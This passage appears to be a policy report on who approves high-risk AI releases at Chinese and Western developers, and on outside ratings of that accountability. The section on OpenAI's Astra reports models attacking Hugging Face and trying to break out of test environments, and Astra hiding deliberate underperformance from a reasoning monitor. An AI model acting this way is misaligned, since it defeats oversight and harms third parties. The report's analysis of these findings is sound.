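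Companies have also disclosed little about the tests that any decision would depend on. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The nine were those considered here, with StepFun in place of Huawei. Only 31 releases had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private, but for most of these models, outsiders do not know who approved the release or what evidence that person had.

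News reports about internal departments don't identify who makes catastrophic-risk decisions. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new department near the top of ByteDance's organisation. The department reportedly finds, cleans and generates data for the company's models and checks the quality of that data. This work has some bearing on risk, because poor data can make a model less safe. But the article does not suggest that the head of the department approves releases, and no ByteDance statement was found that gives anyone that power.

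### Ethics committees and responsible persons in Chinese rules

A draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), went further than the Alliance by requiring technology companies that create AI models to have an ethics review committee or outsource the work. The committee would confirm that the technology did not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

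The ministry and nine other government departments issued final trial measures in April 2026. They apply to research and development that may endanger human rights, public safety, health or the environment, according to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*.

These rules may explain why DeepSeek gave the decision to an ethics committee, whereas most American developers give it to executives. The committee's name and the title of the measures both use the term "AI science and technology ethics". If DeepSeek needed such a committee anyway, letting it approve the release of weights would have been convenient.

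Other Chinese developers may therefore have ethics committees too, or pay someone else to do the reviews. The draft's wording would seem to cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model endangers human life. But an ethics committee does not necessarily make decisions about catastrophic risk. It could approve a research project at the start and have no say in whether the finished model is released. DeepSeek's policy is more informative than the legal requirement because it connects the committee to a specific decision.

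The government's guidance increasingly covers the same dangers as Western frameworks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that models have begun to improve themselves and raises the question of whether the technology could develop beyond human control. (It is separate from the similarly titled framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.) Its guidelines cover the whole industry, from developers to users, but leave each developer to decide which of its staff can approve a model.

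Regulatory filings are another place where a name might appear. Since 2022, companies have had to register certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, including news feeds and chatbots. An employee listed in a filing as responsible for an algorithm would therefore probably answer for its content and data security, and might have no part in deciding whether a model is too good at hacking to release. Publishing weights for download may not count as providing a service to the public. If it doesn't, a company could make the kind of release that is hardest to reverse without such a filing.

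## Decisions on record and outside ratings of accountability

Companies usually write as "we" when they announce that they have held back a dangerous model or released one with extra safeguards, even if their frameworks assign the decision to someone. When Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, outsiders had no published procedure to compare the decision with. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have published their procedures, and five of their decisions since May 2025 have enough of a public record to examine.

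| Date | Decision | Main danger | Who announced it | What outsiders can tell about who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic | The policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark with added safeguards | Chemical and biological weapons | Meta | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the risk level |
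| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Cyberattacks | OpenAI | Nothing specific |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | Cyberattacks | OpenAI | "OpenAI leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Security and alignment in general | Dario Amodei | Amodei presumably approved it, possibly with others |

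### Anthropic's stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy, as METR quotes it, set the relevant threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did.

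Anthropic made the announcement in its own name, but if it followed its policy, Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the determination. They had less discretion than they would have today, because the policy then required stricter safeguards whenever a model's danger was in doubt.

### Meta's release of Muse Spark

Meta's full report on Muse Spark, dated 28 April 2026, identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the "key decision-makers" for the model's "risk threshold determinations". Meta had announced the model's safety results on 8 April, along with its new framework. Few companies have identified the positions responsible for a judgement about a particular model.

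Testers could not rule out that the model would help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. It did substantially better than human experts on questions about biology and laboratory troubleshooting. The two officers rated the model's risk without safeguards as high. Meta then added filters, refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to moderate.

Meta was less clear about who approved the release itself. It wrote that the officers had coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and that the review had produced "alignment on deployment scope". This could mean that everyone agreed, or that the Chief AI Officer decided and the others accepted the decision. One passage of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, but the report does not confirm that Alexandr Wang gave it.

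How widely to release Muse Spark was itself an important decision. Meta offered the model only through its own assistant, without an API for outside developers, and focused its tests on the dangers most relevant to that kind of release. It thought the model might also help highly skilled groups develop new biological weapons, but postponed a full assessment of that danger until a future deployment called for one. The postponement required someone to judge that the narrower release made it safe to wait.

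Meta also gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of users before the final assessment. By then it had carried out a preliminary assessment and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards. As with the release, the report does not identify who authorised these trials.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, again rated a model as high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The ratings covered only the danger from releasing the model, so they did not show who had accepted the risk of the cyber tests in which the model hacked a third party.

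### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's similar problem began on 7 August. The company gave the news to a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and then published a statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In it, the company said it had concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

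A model reaches that threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also required monitoring of every use in which the model could act through tools. It took both steps under the Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

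The statement's listed author was "OpenAI". The Next Web pointed out soon afterwards that the company had not said who made the August decision. Under the framework, Sam Altman or his delegate should have made it. The process took only days, so the Safety Advisory Group may have had little time to advise. OpenAI also reorganised its safety work that summer, which makes it hard to guess who assembled the evidence.

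OpenAI had also stopped other work after its models attacked Hugging Face. It immediately paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

These pauses fit the Preparedness Framework less well, because they responded mainly to a security failure in research. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The company reported that the decision brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A decision that expensive would normally reach the chief executive, but OpenAI did not attribute the pauses to Altman or anyone else.

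The least visible decision may have been to restart the large training run for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI did on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical. Somebody had therefore judged that the new security was good enough to train successors to a model that OpenAI already suspected was Critical. That judgement could easily matter more than a decision about release, because a dangerous model can do damage inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

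### The release of a Critical model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, but below the High threshold for improving AI systems.

According to the card, an internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This matches the procedure in the framework, and the wording suggests that the group and the leadership agreed. The card does not show whether Altman made the determination himself or delegated it.

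Both parts of the decision required judgement. The evidence on whether Astra was Critical was strong but mixed. OpenAI's experts asked the model to attack a web browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

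Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's decision-makers could have relied on those failures to avoid the Critical rating but did not, which is some evidence that the process can produce a result the company doesn't want.

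The judgement about safeguards is harder to assess. Astra behaved much better than its predecessor in ordinary tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, the older model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when run without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But Astra was also better at hiding misconduct on request. When testers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal it, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of the older model's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

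OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if Astra attempted it unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute tested some of the abilities a model would need to evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. Whoever accepted the residual risk had to decide that Astra's good behaviour in tests and several layers of monitoring outweighed these gaps. The full Safeguards Report might explain their reasoning, but OpenAI has published only a summary.

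On 29 September OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the card. Running continuously gives a dangerous model more opportunities to act. The statement about the leadership's determination concerns Astra's public launch, so it does not clearly show that the same people reconsidered the risk for dots.

### Amodei's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

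The delay appears to have been decided outside the framework, because Amodei did not attribute it to a threshold or a Risk Report. He may not have acted alone, since the Responsible Scaling Officer has a role in some development decisions.

If Anthropic pauses because a Risk Report finds the danger unacceptable, the chief executive and the officer have to approve a new assessment before they can justify going ahead. A voluntary delay has no such condition, and whoever imposed it can presumably end it when they choose. After a voluntary delay, the company could resume in January with only slightly better security and still comply with the policy.

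Amodei put his own name to the announcement, which OpenAI's leaders did not do in August. Readers therefore know whom to hold to the promise, but a framework would have given them better grounds to object if he broke it.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades accountability

Outside reviewers mostly rate the documents, because they seldom know who made a particular decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest of these ratings. The institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu replied.

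Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. Most of the evidence about decision-makers is in the area called Safety Frameworks. One of its four indicators is risk governance, which covers who decides, who advises, who audits and who oversees, as well as safety culture and transparency. (The area called Governance and Accountability is mainly about legal structure and whistleblowing.)

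| Company | Who decides, according to the institute | Who oversees | Safety Frameworks grade | Framework assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with an unclear power of veto | B- | Version 3.2, since amended |
| OpenAI | The leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee | C+ | Version 2, still in force |
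| Google DeepMind | No role identified | No board committee named | C | Version 3.1, still in force |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director | The board, with unspecified power over deployment | C- | Version 2, still in force |
| xAI | Not defined | Nobody identified | D | August 2025, since replaced |
| Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud | No framework | No framework | D- | None |
| DeepSeek | No framework | No framework | F | None, but published one in December 2026 |
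| Mistral | No framework | No framework | F | None |

The grades are a poor guide to accountability because the experts also considered how well each company identifies, measures and reduces risk, and they could weight the indicators as they liked. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta even though it identifies no decision-maker and Meta identifies two. The institute did not publish a separate grade for risk governance.

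The written comments are more useful. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer, because it is unclear which internal body could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also notes that xAI has no defined decision-maker and no body to advise, audit or oversee one. The experts thought this made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

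OpenAI's framework makes clear who decides, but the institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then make the decisions itself, or at least be able to veto them, instead of only advising. This would check a chief executive under commercial pressure, but it would work much better if the leadership no longer appointed the group's members.

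Criticism of Meta changed after the company identified its decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) called Meta's decision-making authority unclear. Meta's new framework of April 2026 gave that authority to two offices. By July, the experts were instead criticising the board's lack of power over deployment.

For the Chinese companies, the institute had to rely on the industry's shared safety commitments. It cites a July 2025 version that calls on companies to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety". This is more specific than the 2024 promise to set up teams, and it suggests that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba should each have such a person. It does not require them to publish the leader's name or let the leader block a release. Zhipu's survey response describes a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, but the centre works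 on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing safeguards.

### Where a grade rests on an old document

The institute judged xAI on its August 2025 framework, although xAI had replaced it on 30 December, five months before the cutoff for evidence. This affects the institute's criticism that the framework did not mention audits. Only the December version mentioned them, so the criticism fits the current framework better than the one in force when the experts started grading.

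DeepSeek's F is out of date for a different reason. The institute graded the company before DeepSeek published its policy. The role of DeepSeek's ethics committee deserves a higher mark for decision-making, but how much higher is hard to guess while the members remain unidentified. Anthropic's grade is more reliable because the company's changelog lists no change to the officer's powers since version 3.2.

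Audits may soon matter more. The institute's grading sheets cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. If a developer's framework identifies the officer who must approve a model, an auditor can easily check whether that officer did. If the framework refers only to an "appropriate" function, as Google's does, the auditor would first have to find out which function the company means.

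### Scores for having a risk officer

The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit that has published its own ratings of the companies, most recently in July 2026. SaferAI also gave the institute evidence, so the two sets of ratings are not fully independent, although the institute's experts did all of its grading.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which is whether the developer has a dedicated executive risk officer. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The median was 0%, and the other eight developers apparently scored nothing.

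The criterion measures something other than whether a framework identifies a decision owner. OpenAI's framework is clearer than Microsoft's about who makes the final decision, yet OpenAI scored lower because it did not describe a dedicated risk officer. A risk officer is valuable because they are a senior person whose main job is to worry about danger, whereas the final decision at OpenAI belongs to a chief executive with many other responsibilities.

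A good argument for the criterion is that other dangerous industries use such officers to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. But it can give a developer too much credit for a title. Both of Anthropic's officers have held another senior post in the company, and the policy does not protect the officer from dismissal. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who could have checked whether an officer had any real influence.

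These scores date from December 2025, before Meta published version 2 of its framework. Meta might now earn some credit for its Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for risk assessment and has a share in decisions. But a reviewer could reasonably withhold full marks because the Director reports to the executive who runs the laboratory.

### METR's comparison and the smaller developers

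METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, also from December 2025, records whether each one contains any of nine elements and illustrates those elements with excerpts, without scoring the frameworks. Its accountability category is so broad that xAI's unidentified risk owners count the same as Anthropic's two approvers. The comparison is more useful for finding the relevant passages than for ranking the companies.

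The comparison is also already out of date for most of the seven large developers covered earlier. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all replaced the versions of their policies that METR used, and only OpenAI's and Amazon's appear to still be in force. A reader who relied on Meta's old policy would get the wrong answer for that company.

The other five developers on METR's list are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. Naver's framework is unusual in leaving final decisions to the company's board or a risk management committee. G42's relies on a governance board that includes its Chief Responsible AI Officer. G42 and Cohere each earned partial credit for a role resembling an executive risk officer. Naver earned none, and apparently neither did Magic or NVIDIA. However, a board that makes the final decision, as Naver's can, may be a stronger check than an officer who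 only advises.
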